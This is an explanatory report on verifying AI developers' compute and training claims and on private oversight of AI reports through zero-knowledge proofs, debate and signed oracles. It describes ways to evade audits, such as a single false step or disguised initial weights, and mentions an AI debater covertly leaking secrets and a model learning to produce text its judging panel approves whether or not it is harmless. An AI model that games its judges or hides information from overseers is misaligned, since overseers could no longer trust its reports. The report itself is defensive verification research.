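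Developers can estimate the number of training operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by 6. For each token, the model uses about two operations per weight to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to learn from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU threshold. A developer that trained the same model but reported only a quarter of the tokens would appear to be just below the threshold, and an overseer could not easily detect the underreporting from the finished weights.

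An international agreement to limit training would face the same problem. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for checking compliance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a verification method for AI training to exist before negotiations begin.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

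The weights stay fixed when a model answers a question, but training changes them at every step. In each step, the model makes predictions and a loss function measures how wrong they are. A backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Finally, the optimiser adjusts the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 3 the model answers 6, but the right answer is 9. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, and the model's answer improves to 8.7. To prove this step, the developer shows that it knows an old weight w, a new weight w′, an input x and a right answer t such that

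w′ = w − 0.1(wx − t)x.

The proof of a training step must also show that x and t are in the committed dataset and that the old and new weights match their commitments. A proof of the whole run links these steps, so that the new weights from one step are the old weights in the next.

Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, and the widely used optimiser Adam adds a square root and a division for every weight. Llama 3.1 405B was trained this way on 16,384 GPUs.

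*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists how long earlier systems took to prove training. ZkAudit, the audit system described in the previous section, took 328 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds per step for a model with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps would take 28 years. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, takes about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones.

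Even if a proof of training had only FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times, which would bring the cost for the same run to $50 trillion.

### Sums that depend on their order

GPUs make training even harder to prove because they round the result of each calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, so the result depends on how it groups the numbers.

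Most proof systems use finite-field arithmetic (whole numbers modulo a large prime), which has no rounding, so the order of a sum doesn't affect the result. The matrix check in the FlashProve section depends on this because its two blended results must match exactly.

Rounding can make such a check reject an honest answer. Suppose two entries of a product should both be 1,004, and the three-digit computer stores each as 1,000. Adding the stored entries gives 2,000. Adding the two columns of the weight matrix first and then multiplying gives 2,008, which rounds to 2,010.

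FlashProve avoids the problem by using a whole-number model, but this works less well for training. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can accumulate. A proof about a whole-number run would then apply to different weights from those the developer's GPUs produced. The developer could train in whole numbers from the start, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier developer does this for a full run.

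One proposed method proves the rounded calculation itself. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and uses equations to check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Checking one multiplication and addition is estimated to take about 90 equations.

However, this estimate assumes that the GPU adds the products one at a time and rounds each total to the nearest value. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total at once and cuts off the extra digits. Equations for ordinary rounding would reject some genuine A100 results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of chip currently needs its own hand-built equations.

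### Making training repeatable

A developer can prove a past step by running it again, but only if the second run gives exactly the same numbers. Cankaya found that getting the same numbers is easier than many engineers assume, at least for inference. Repeated runs of the same model matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and the way the model was split across GPUs stayed the same, even if the individual cards differed.

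The only random differences in these tests came from some programs for compressed models, where parallel threads added to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Most other differences arose because the software grouped sums differently when the number of requests in a batch changed. A provider can account for this by recording the batch size, which is one number per pass through the model.

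Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. It correctly predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. An auditor could therefore check a calculation without owning the same GPUs, although the program is still too slow for large-scale use.

Another approach is to make the results independent of the batch size. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab did this, which reduced speed by about 20%. DeepSeek reports that similar software for its V4 models has minimal overhead.

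Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much exact repeatability slows the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the extra time was spent on the backward pass through attention. The slowdown may be greater with even longer sequences.

Large models also need several GPUs to share a single matrix multiplication and add up their results. The researchers found that the fastest method for this was not repeatable for large messages. The repeatable alternatives lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth, so the researchers propose writing a new program for this step.

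### Committing to a run and checking samples of it

The June 2026 proposal combines commitments, network monitoring and random challenges in five steps.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its training specification, dataset and initial weights. The specification describes every operation in a training step and stays secret. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
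2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them, starting from the initial weights, and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the developer hashes six sets of values in each layer at every step. It publishes these hashes in a chain in which each link depends on the one before. Devices on the network cables hash the messages between machines.
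4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link, which fixes the whole chain. The auditor then reveals its random number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
5. The developer runs the chosen steps again and proves that the results match the hashes and the specification.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. The program only checks values the GPUs have already calculated, which takes far less computation than repeating the training inside the proof. The same public program works for any model. The model's specification is a secret input, so the proof reveals nothing about its design except the number of layers and approximate size.

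For example, suppose one machine holds the first layer of a small network and another holds the second. The auditor picks one output of the first layer. The developer gives the checking program the inputs and weights behind that output, and the program confirms that they match the published hashes. It recalculates the output and applies the layer's simple function to get the activation. Finally, it confirms that the activation appears in the right place in the network device's recording of the message between the two machines, and the auditor sees only that the check passed.

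The auditor would check 4,605 values in most of the matrices in a challenged step. If 1% of the values in a matrix are wrong, the auditor has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all. Checking a whole step of Llama 3.1 405B this way takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ equations. Without sampling, a single matrix product in one layer would take about twice as many.

### Why commitments alone are not enough

Without the network devices, the auditor would rely only on the developer's own hashes. The developer could make a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place on the main cluster. For example, it could train a small model on a few machines elsewhere and publish the hashes from that run as the main cluster's. It would pass every challenge about the small model while the main cluster trained a much larger one.

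With the devices in place, the developer also has to explain the messages the auditor recorded. If the software settings are fixed, the inputs to a step determine exactly what each machine sends to the others. Messages from the larger model would not match the published hashes, and messages from the small one would be missing.

In the strongest version of the proposal, the auditor owns the devices and installs them on the cables. In a weaker version that would be quicker to deploy, programmable network cards in the developer's own machines sign the hashes. The auditor then has to trust the maker of the cards.

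Neither version is ready. The devices would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has built an open design that outsiders could inspect. The software that moves data between Nvidia GPUs has no stable public message format, so the auditor can't yet tell where a particular value should appear. The devices can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and they can't detect training in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about.

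### Checking a compute report

To show that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations before training. The specification determines how many operations each step takes. The proof for each step includes a running total and shows that this total is still below the maximum.

If a developer tried to exceed the limit by using a larger model than it declared, the weights would not fit the shape in the specification. If it ran extra steps, the network devices would record more rounds of messages than the chain contains.

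A developer could also train on data outside the committed dataset. If it uses α times as much data as it declared, a random check of the training inputs finds undeclared data with probability 1 − 1/α, and Q checks all miss it with probability α^(−Q). A developer that reports a quarter of its tokens has an α of 4, so four checks catch it more than 99% of the time. If it hides 10% extra data, α is 1.1 and the auditor needs 49 checks to reach 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute report for a $100 million training run would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

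The protocol fixes the initial weights but doesn't yet prove that they are random, which is an especially serious gap for compute thresholds. A developer could secretly use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model elsewhere, commit to the result as its "initial weights", and then openly train for another 8 × 10²⁴. Every check would pass, and the reported total would be below the EU threshold. Generating the initial weights from a public random number with a published formula could close the gap. The researchers list proof of where the weights came from as a future upgrade.

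The same system could support claims about training data. For example, a developer could prove that a public classifier flags less than 1% of a random sample of that data as dangerous biology.

### Measurements and forecasts

The proposal's overhead estimate of 2% to 10% combines one set of measurements with several projections. The table shows the estimates for a $100 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

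| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable calculations | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected from a slower early version |
| Storing recent weights | Below 0.1% | Calculated from the size of the weights |
| Proofs for sampled challenges | About 0.33% | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |

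The proving estimate assumes that each GPU can handle a million equations per second, which the researchers say may be optimistic. It covers about 10,600 small challenges and only 10 proofs of complete steps. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000.

The 500,000-fold figure and the new estimate therefore measure different things. Proving all 100,000 steps of a training run at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, even though each proof checks only a sample of the values. The overhead falls to a few per cent because the auditor leaves almost all the steps unchecked.

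The storage figure also assumes that the developer keeps the weights from only the last 100 steps. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 GB, so 100 steps need 81 TB, a modest amount for a large cluster. Keeping all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. To answer a challenge about an older step, the developer would have to restart from an earlier saved copy and exactly repeat the training up to that step.

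The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029. They estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years. Their forecast depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a complete backward pass with ordinary GPU arithmetic for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this for a language model and that failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

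The protocol also leaves out much of how developers train frontier models:

- Mixture-of-experts models choose which parts to use for each token, while the protocol assumes that the specification fixes the calculation in advance.
- In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so the developer would also have to prove how the model produced them and how they earned their rewards.
- Training across several data centres would need monitoring on links that different organisations control.

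The researchers suggest starting with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can determine the reward. If a second model scores the answers instead, the developer would have to prove how it trained that model too.

### What random challenges miss

Sampling works well against cheating that affects many steps. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random challenges have a 95.1% chance of including at least one of them, by the formula in the section on spot checks. With 1,000 challenges, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 23,000.

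If only one of a million steps is false, 300 challenges have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Reaching a 95% chance would take 950,000 challenges. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their protocol as "detection-grade".

A developer could use a single false step to replace all the weights with those of a model it had trained elsewhere, then continue training honestly. Every later step would follow correctly from the one before, so only the false step would fail a check, and the auditor would almost certainly not check it.

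Proving every step would remove this weakness. The researchers mention recursive proofs, in which each new proof also covers all the earlier ones, as a possible method. These keep the final proof small, but the developer still has to do the computation needed to prove every step.

### Certifying the finished weights instead

zkLLMPoT, which stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", lets a developer prove a finished model's loss on a text but, despite its name, proves nothing about the training process. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to each next word in the text. As in the commit-sample-prove protocol of the previous section, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text.

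A model's loss can be evidence that training had the claimed effect. In experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor that required a loss below 1.1 would accept the retrained model and reject the original.

The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people. An unusually low loss on a book suggests that the model has memorised it, but doesn't prove that the developer trained on the book itself, because other documents may have quoted it at length.

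The time needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial inputs to get these totals, and estimated some of the times for larger models from measurements at smaller sizes.

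Proving takes about 20 milliseconds per token per billion parameters for the largest model, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for FlashProve, which used a newer GPU and batching. Both systems prove only a forward pass, so a developer could probably get the same kind of certificate much faster by adapting a system like FlashProve.

Such a certificate can't help enforce a compute threshold. The proof would still be valid if the developer had used ten times as many operations as it reported, or had stolen the weights. A proof of the training process could expose a false compute report, but the overseer would still need tests to learn how the model behaves.

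### Recomputing the sample in a secure room

An auditor could also check the sampled steps by rerunning them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this as plan A for an agreement between rival states, with zero-knowledge proofs as plan B if they become practical. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, aims for a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market.

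As in the June 2026 proposal, network devices hash the traffic and the developer keeps the original data. When the other state challenges some of the hashes, the data goes into a sealed room in the developer's own data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set repeats the calculation, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

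Both sides inspect simple optical parts that copy signals or let light pass in only one direction. Each side can then see everything that the other side's computers send out. This design doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, and rival states might never manage to build one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

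Each side can also use a fast GPU that it doesn't trust. A small trusted computer sends the GPU the inputs, then compares the GPU's output with the developer's claimed result. It doesn't send the GPU that result, so a compromised GPU can't copy it.

Recomputing training steps would probably cost less than proving them. In a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, an average step costs $1,000. If the computers in the room were as efficient as the original cluster, repeating 1,000 steps on all three sets would cost about $3 million and check every value. Zero-knowledge proofs of the same steps would cost about $14 million by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate, and would check only some of the values. The computers in the room can also run new software on old records, including AI models that search the training data for forbidden content.

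The main disadvantage is that the developer's weights and data enter a room with a rival's computers. Guards and sensors have to prevent leaks, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. With a zero-knowledge proof, the rival's computers never handle the weights or data.

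Plan B already looks more realistic for inference. Cankaya calculates that if 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 produced proofs at the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 system, they could prove about 11,000 random requests a day. If all the proofs passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, the same GPUs could prove about 930,000 short requests and lower that limit to about 0.0003%. No comparable system exists for training a large model.

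Both plans need repeatable calculations, working network devices and a way to tell cheating from accidents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that a GPU silently corrupts a calculation about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would then have 100 to 1,000 such errors. If they fall in different steps and the auditor challenges 1% of the steps, an honest developer should expect one to ten of the challenged steps to contain an error it can't reproduce. If the auditor excused all such errors to avoid failing honest developers, a dishonest one could blame a false step on faulty hardware.

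## Reports that depend on human judgement or experiment

A training step is a calculation, so a computer can repeat it and a proof can cover it. Some claims by AI systems depend on answers that no known program can calculate, because they come from a person or an experiment. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method lets an AI system prove every claim of this kind without revealing the data behind it. They also found a workaround, but it requires the overseer to trust whoever gives the answers.

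### A medical file and a molecule

In the first section's example, an AI system reports to an employer that an employee is fit to work at heights. Checking this takes a physician's judgement about the employee's medical records, which the employee shouldn't have to hand over.

In the other example, an AI system designs a drug molecule and reports that it has certain properties. A company that might invest in the drug wants evidence. To run an assay, a laboratory test of a property such as toxicity, the company would need a sample of the molecule. A chemist could then work out the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret, from the sample.

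Both claims involve an oracle-aided computation. In the first section's notation, each claim is that some secret w satisfies Dᶠ(x, w) = 1. The procedure D queries the oracle f, here the physician or the assay, about w and accepts if the answers support the published conclusion x. The conclusion must also identify the employee or the molecule, because otherwise the prover could, for example, use a healthier person's file.

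The proofs in earlier sections turn a whole calculation into equations, but nobody can write equations for how a physician decides. D can only send f a question and read the answer. A proof could cover everything D does with the answers, but the prover might have made the answers up. The employer could catch this by asking the physician the same questions, but would then see the medical details they contain.

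### What the theorem says

The theorem applies to the random oracle model. The first section used a random oracle, which is a completely random function, to represent a hash function, but here one represents the physician or the laboratory. A method that worked for every oracle would also have to work for random ones.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that in this model, some oracle-aided computation has no witness-hiding argument. Witness hiding is a weaker requirement than zero knowledge. The verifier may learn a lot about the secret, as long as it can't recover all of it or find another secret that would support the same claim. The theorem is also generous in other ways:

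- The protocol has to resist only cheats that run in polynomial time.
- The honest prover and the verifier may run for any polynomial amount of time, so checking the claim may take far longer than the original computation.

Even under these conditions, no protocol works. Nobody can feasibly find the secret in this computation from the claim alone, so a zero-knowledge protocol would also be witness hiding. The theorem therefore rules out zero knowledge as well.

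### A table with a secret row

The proof uses a computation that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan designed for an earlier theorem in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). The random oracle fills a table of 2ᵐ rows and m columns with 0s and 1s, and each row has an m-bit label. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label. D looks up the m entries in the row and accepts if they are all 0.

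In the drug example, each label would describe a molecule and each column would be a test, with 0 for a pass. The claim is that some molecule passes every test. Anyone who wants a test result must submit the molecule's structure.

This table shows an example with m = 3. The two versions differ only in row 101.

| Row label | Original entries | Altered entries |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
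| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

Each row is all zeros with probability 2⁻ᵐ. A random table has no such row with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)^(2ᵐ), which is 0.34 for m = 3 and approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as m grows. The claim is therefore false for more than a third of random tables. When it is true and m is large, finding the row without help is infeasible. With m = 128, a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰.

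Suppose this claim has a complete and sound protocol, and a cheating prover runs it on the original table, which has no all-zero row. The cheating prover picks a row at random, say 101, and runs the honest prover's program with 101 as the secret. Whenever the program looks up an entry in row 101, the cheating prover returns 0. For every other row, it returns the true entry. The program therefore behaves as it would on the altered table, while the verifier reads the original.

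Now compare two conversations:

- The original table is real and the prover is the cheat. The claim is false, so a sound verifier almost always rejects it.
- The altered table is real and the prover is honest. The claim is true, so the verifier almost always accepts it.

The same program writes the prover's messages in both conversations, and it gets the same entries in both. A verifier that never looked up row 101 would see the same messages and entries each time and reach the same decision, which would be wrong in one of the two conversations. So when the claim is true, the verifier must look up row 101, which requires knowing the label, the prover's secret.

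The verifier can't solve this by also looking up many other rows. Even if it looked up a million, anyone with its notes could test them all and find the one that contains only zeros.

A protocol also cannot ignore the altered table as a special case. If someone takes a random table with no all-zero row and replaces a random row with zeros, the result has the same distribution as a random table with exactly one all-zero row.

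The exact theorem states that, for large m, three probabilities add up to at least about 1/e: that an honest prover fails, that a cheat succeeds, and that someone can recover a witness from the verifier's notes. If the first two are 1% each, the probability that a witness leaks is at least about 35%. This figure is an average over all random tables, and only about 37% of them have exactly one all-zero row. For those tables, the verifier looks up the secret row at least about 95% of the time.

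### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their judges. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge may miss a mistake in a long argument but recognise it when the opponent points it out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract that must be correct in every passage. Suppose it has 1,000 clauses. One AI system claims that the contract is sound and predicts what a human expert would say about each clause. Its opponent names one clause where it thinks the prediction is wrong, and the expert reads only that clause. An honest and capable opponent wins by naming a bad clause if there is one, and no opponent can win if there isn't.

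In debate, a constant number of human judgements is provably enough under certain assumptions, however long the computation is. The honest side also needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem. However, the number of judgements can still be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version for judges whose answers vary, in which K limits how much a small change in the judge's answers can affect the result. By the protocol's formula, when K is 1, settling a dispute about a human judgement takes about 20 million answers. The constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice would require, but the figure shows that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that debate will need few human answers.

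Brown-Cohen and colleagues also intend human judges mainly for training. Once the AI systems are in use, no human takes part, and the overseer trusts an answer unless the opponent objects. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) criticise the assumption that the two sides are equally able and that one of them is truthful. A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument whose flaw is too hard for the opponent to find.

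Chiesa and colleagues show that adding a second prover doesn't help with privacy, although it reduces the number of questions the judge has to ask. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the prover that makes the claim knows it, the secret has to be safe from both the opponent and the judge, who may cooperate.

It isn't safe, because the honest opponent and the judge together amount to an ordinary verifier facing a single prover. This combined protocol is complete because an honest prover wins the debate against any opponent, and sound because the honest opponent defeats any cheating prover. The earlier theorem then applies, so the opponent and the judge together learn the secret row. The argument requires the honest opponent to run in polynomial time, as it does in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

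A debate can also leak secrets unrelated to the verdict. In the debates that Holland and colleagues analyse, a debater reports probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater could therefore shade its reports slightly upwards if a patient has a particular illness and slightly downwards otherwise, and still win. Doubling the shading roughly quadruples the information leaked, and the leak can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers suggest looking for a persistent slant across several rounds, but they don't claim that this would make the transcript confidential.

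### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem proves only that some oracle-aided computation can't have a private proof, so it doesn't rule out private proofs for the fitness report or the drug claim. The rows of a random table are unrelated, whereas similar molecules often behave similarly. A protocol might be able to use such patterns, but someone would have to design it for a particular kind of question and prove that it works.

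The theorem also does not apply to computations without an outside oracle, for which the general zero-knowledge proofs of the first section still work. If an overseer accepted a published AI classifier in place of the physician, the statement would include the classifier's calculation, as it would any other certification predicate. The employer would then have a private proof of what the classifier concluded, but not of what a physician would say.

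Barbara and colleagues list three kinds of oracle whose structure allows short proofs. One kind signs its answers, which Chiesa and colleagues use to make private proofs possible.

### Signed answers

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message.

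When a signed oracle receives a question q, it returns the answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a). The physician would sign each judgement, for example, and the laboratory would sign each test result. An AI system could then send the employer all the questions, answers and signatures, and the employer could check the claim without asking the physician anything. But this would reveal the medical details in the questions, so the AI system proves that it has the signed answers instead of showing them:

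1. The overseer gets the signer's verification key.
2. The AI system runs D on x and w. It sends each of D's questions to the signer, which returns a signed answer.
3. The AI system proves in zero knowledge that it knows a secret w and a list of signed answers for which D accepts x, and that all the signatures are valid.
4. The overseer checks the proof.

The statement in the third step is an ordinary computation, because checking a signature is arithmetic. In the drug example, the investor learns that the laboratory's signed results support the claim, without seeing the molecule or the individual results.

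This prevents the cheat from the impossibility proof, because a prover that invented zeros for row 101 would also need the signer's signature on each one. More generally, the proof in the third step is an argument of knowledge, so a prover that convinces the overseer must have such a list. If the claim is false, the list must contain an answer that the oracle never gave, and the signature on that answer is a forgery.

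The construction assumes that collision-resistant hash functions, which make commitments binding, exist. Here they must stay secure even against an attacker that can query the signer. They are enough to build both the signatures and the zero-knowledge argument. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer used signed oracles for short proofs in 2010, and the 2026 paper adds zero knowledge.

A single run of the basic protocol may accept a false claim with probability about 3/4, so the prover has to repeat it. After 128 runs, the probability falls to about 1 in 10¹⁶. This takes 257 rounds of messages, but the overseer's work grows very slowly with the length of D. Chiesa and colleagues kept the protocol simple to show that the approach is possible, and say that modern hash-based proof systems would make it efficient.

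### What each approach asks the overseer to trust

The signer sees every question, including the medical details or the molecule. It has to keep the questions secret, protect its signing key and sign only genuine answers. If the answers come from a database or an AI model, the signer could be trusted hardware that computes and signs each answer.

How much extra trust this requires depends on the case. An occupational physician would read the employee's records anyway, but a laboratory has to receive a sample of the molecule, and its interests may conflict with the investor's. The developer chooses a laboratory that will keep the molecule's structure secret, and probably pays for the work, while the investor needs one that would sign a result unfavourable to the developer. The two sides could agree on the laboratory in advance, or the statement could require signatures from two laboratories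 that work separately. Each extra laboratory makes a false result less likely but could also leak the structure.

Earlier work on oversight with oracles aimed instead to reduce the number of queries the verifier makes. Barbara and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general with a single prover. If a computation makes t queries to a random oracle and its result can depend on every answer, the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t. Debate avoids this limit by assuming an honest opponent.

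Chen and colleagues avoid it with a single prover by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the computation tolerates any 1% of answers being wrong, for example, a cheat has to falsify more than 1% to change the result, and 300 random checks would probably expose that, as in the previous section. Their full protocols also handle questions that depend on earlier answers. The prover sends a checksum of its answers at the start, so that a cheat can't adjust earlier answers after learning which ones the verifier will check.

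| Approach | What has to be true | Questions the overseer puts to the oracle | Does it hide the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One prover is honest and can find the other's mistakes | A constant number | Not in general |
| Robust computation | The result survives a share ε of wrong answers | About 1/ε | Not in general |
| Signed oracle | The signer signs only genuine answers and protects its key | None, once it has the verification key | Yes, from everyone except the signer |

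Robustness doesn't provide privacy because every check sends a question to the oracle, and one question about a molecule can reveal its whole structure. Many important decisions also aren't robust. A single answer about epilepsy could determine whether someone is fit to work at heights, and a single failed toxicity test could end a drug's development.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one question if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A database operator can meet this condition by calculating values for points between the real entries. A physician can't do the same, because points between two medical files don't correspond to patients the physician could assess.

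### A report that a model was harmless

Suppose a developer reports that its model's conduct last month was harmless. No formula defines "harmless", so the developer and the overseer agree to let a panel of people decide what counts as harmless. The evidence is the model's conversations, which belong to customers and must stay private. In the notation above, w is the set of conversations, f is the panel, and x is the report together with a commitment to the conversations.

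If the overseer put its own questions to the panel, it would have to read the conversations. With signed answers, it could leave the reading to the panel:

1. The developer commits to the conversations as they occur, and public random numbers later select 3,000 of them, as in the section on certified test results.
2. The panel reads each selected conversation, answers a question whose wording both sides have agreed on, and signs the question and its verdict.
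3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the signed questions contain the selected conversations in the agreed wording, and that the panel called at most a certain number of them harmful.

If the panel finds no harmful conversations, the overseer can be 95% confident that the panel would call fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the month's conversations harmful. The reading takes 50 hours at one minute per conversation. The fixed wording matters because people's answers depend on how a question is phrased. Without it, the developer could describe each conversation in the most favourable way.

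Human judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of harmless conversations, a perfectly harmless model would get about 30 bad verdicts. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority verdict, or rephrasing the question. If three judges make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The expected number of bad verdicts would fall to about one, but the reading would take 150 hours. Majority voting wouldn't help with mistakes all the judges share, such as failing to recognise a dangerous chemical recipe.

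The theory assumes the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people sometimes change their minds. Suppose a judge calls a certain harmful conversation harmless 10% of the time. A developer that could submit it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one "harmless" verdict, which it could use in its proof. Chiesa and colleagues have the signer reuse its old signature when a question is repeated. A human panel would need to keep a record of its verdicts, and the agreed wording would stop the developer from slightly altering the question to get a new one.

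Debate could help the panel judge long conversations. A second AI system could search each conversation and point to the worst passage before the panel decides. Only people who can already see the conversation would receive the debaters' messages, so the debate transcript would do less damage if it revealed parts of the conversation. The overseer would still receive only the zero-knowledge proof.

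Even if everyone follows the rules, the proof shows only that the panel judged the conversations harmless. A reply that helped someone commit fraud may look like ordinary business advice to a judge who never learns what happened next. If the developer trains its next model on the panel's verdicts, the model may learn to produce text that the panel approves whether or not the text is harmless, just as a prover can learn to fool a trained verifier.

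The panel's standards may also change as its members learn about new kinds of harm, but signatures on its earlier verdicts stay valid. The overseer could have the panel use a new key each month and accept only verdicts signed with the current one. A developer that wanted to reuse last year's evidence would then have to resubmit the conversations.
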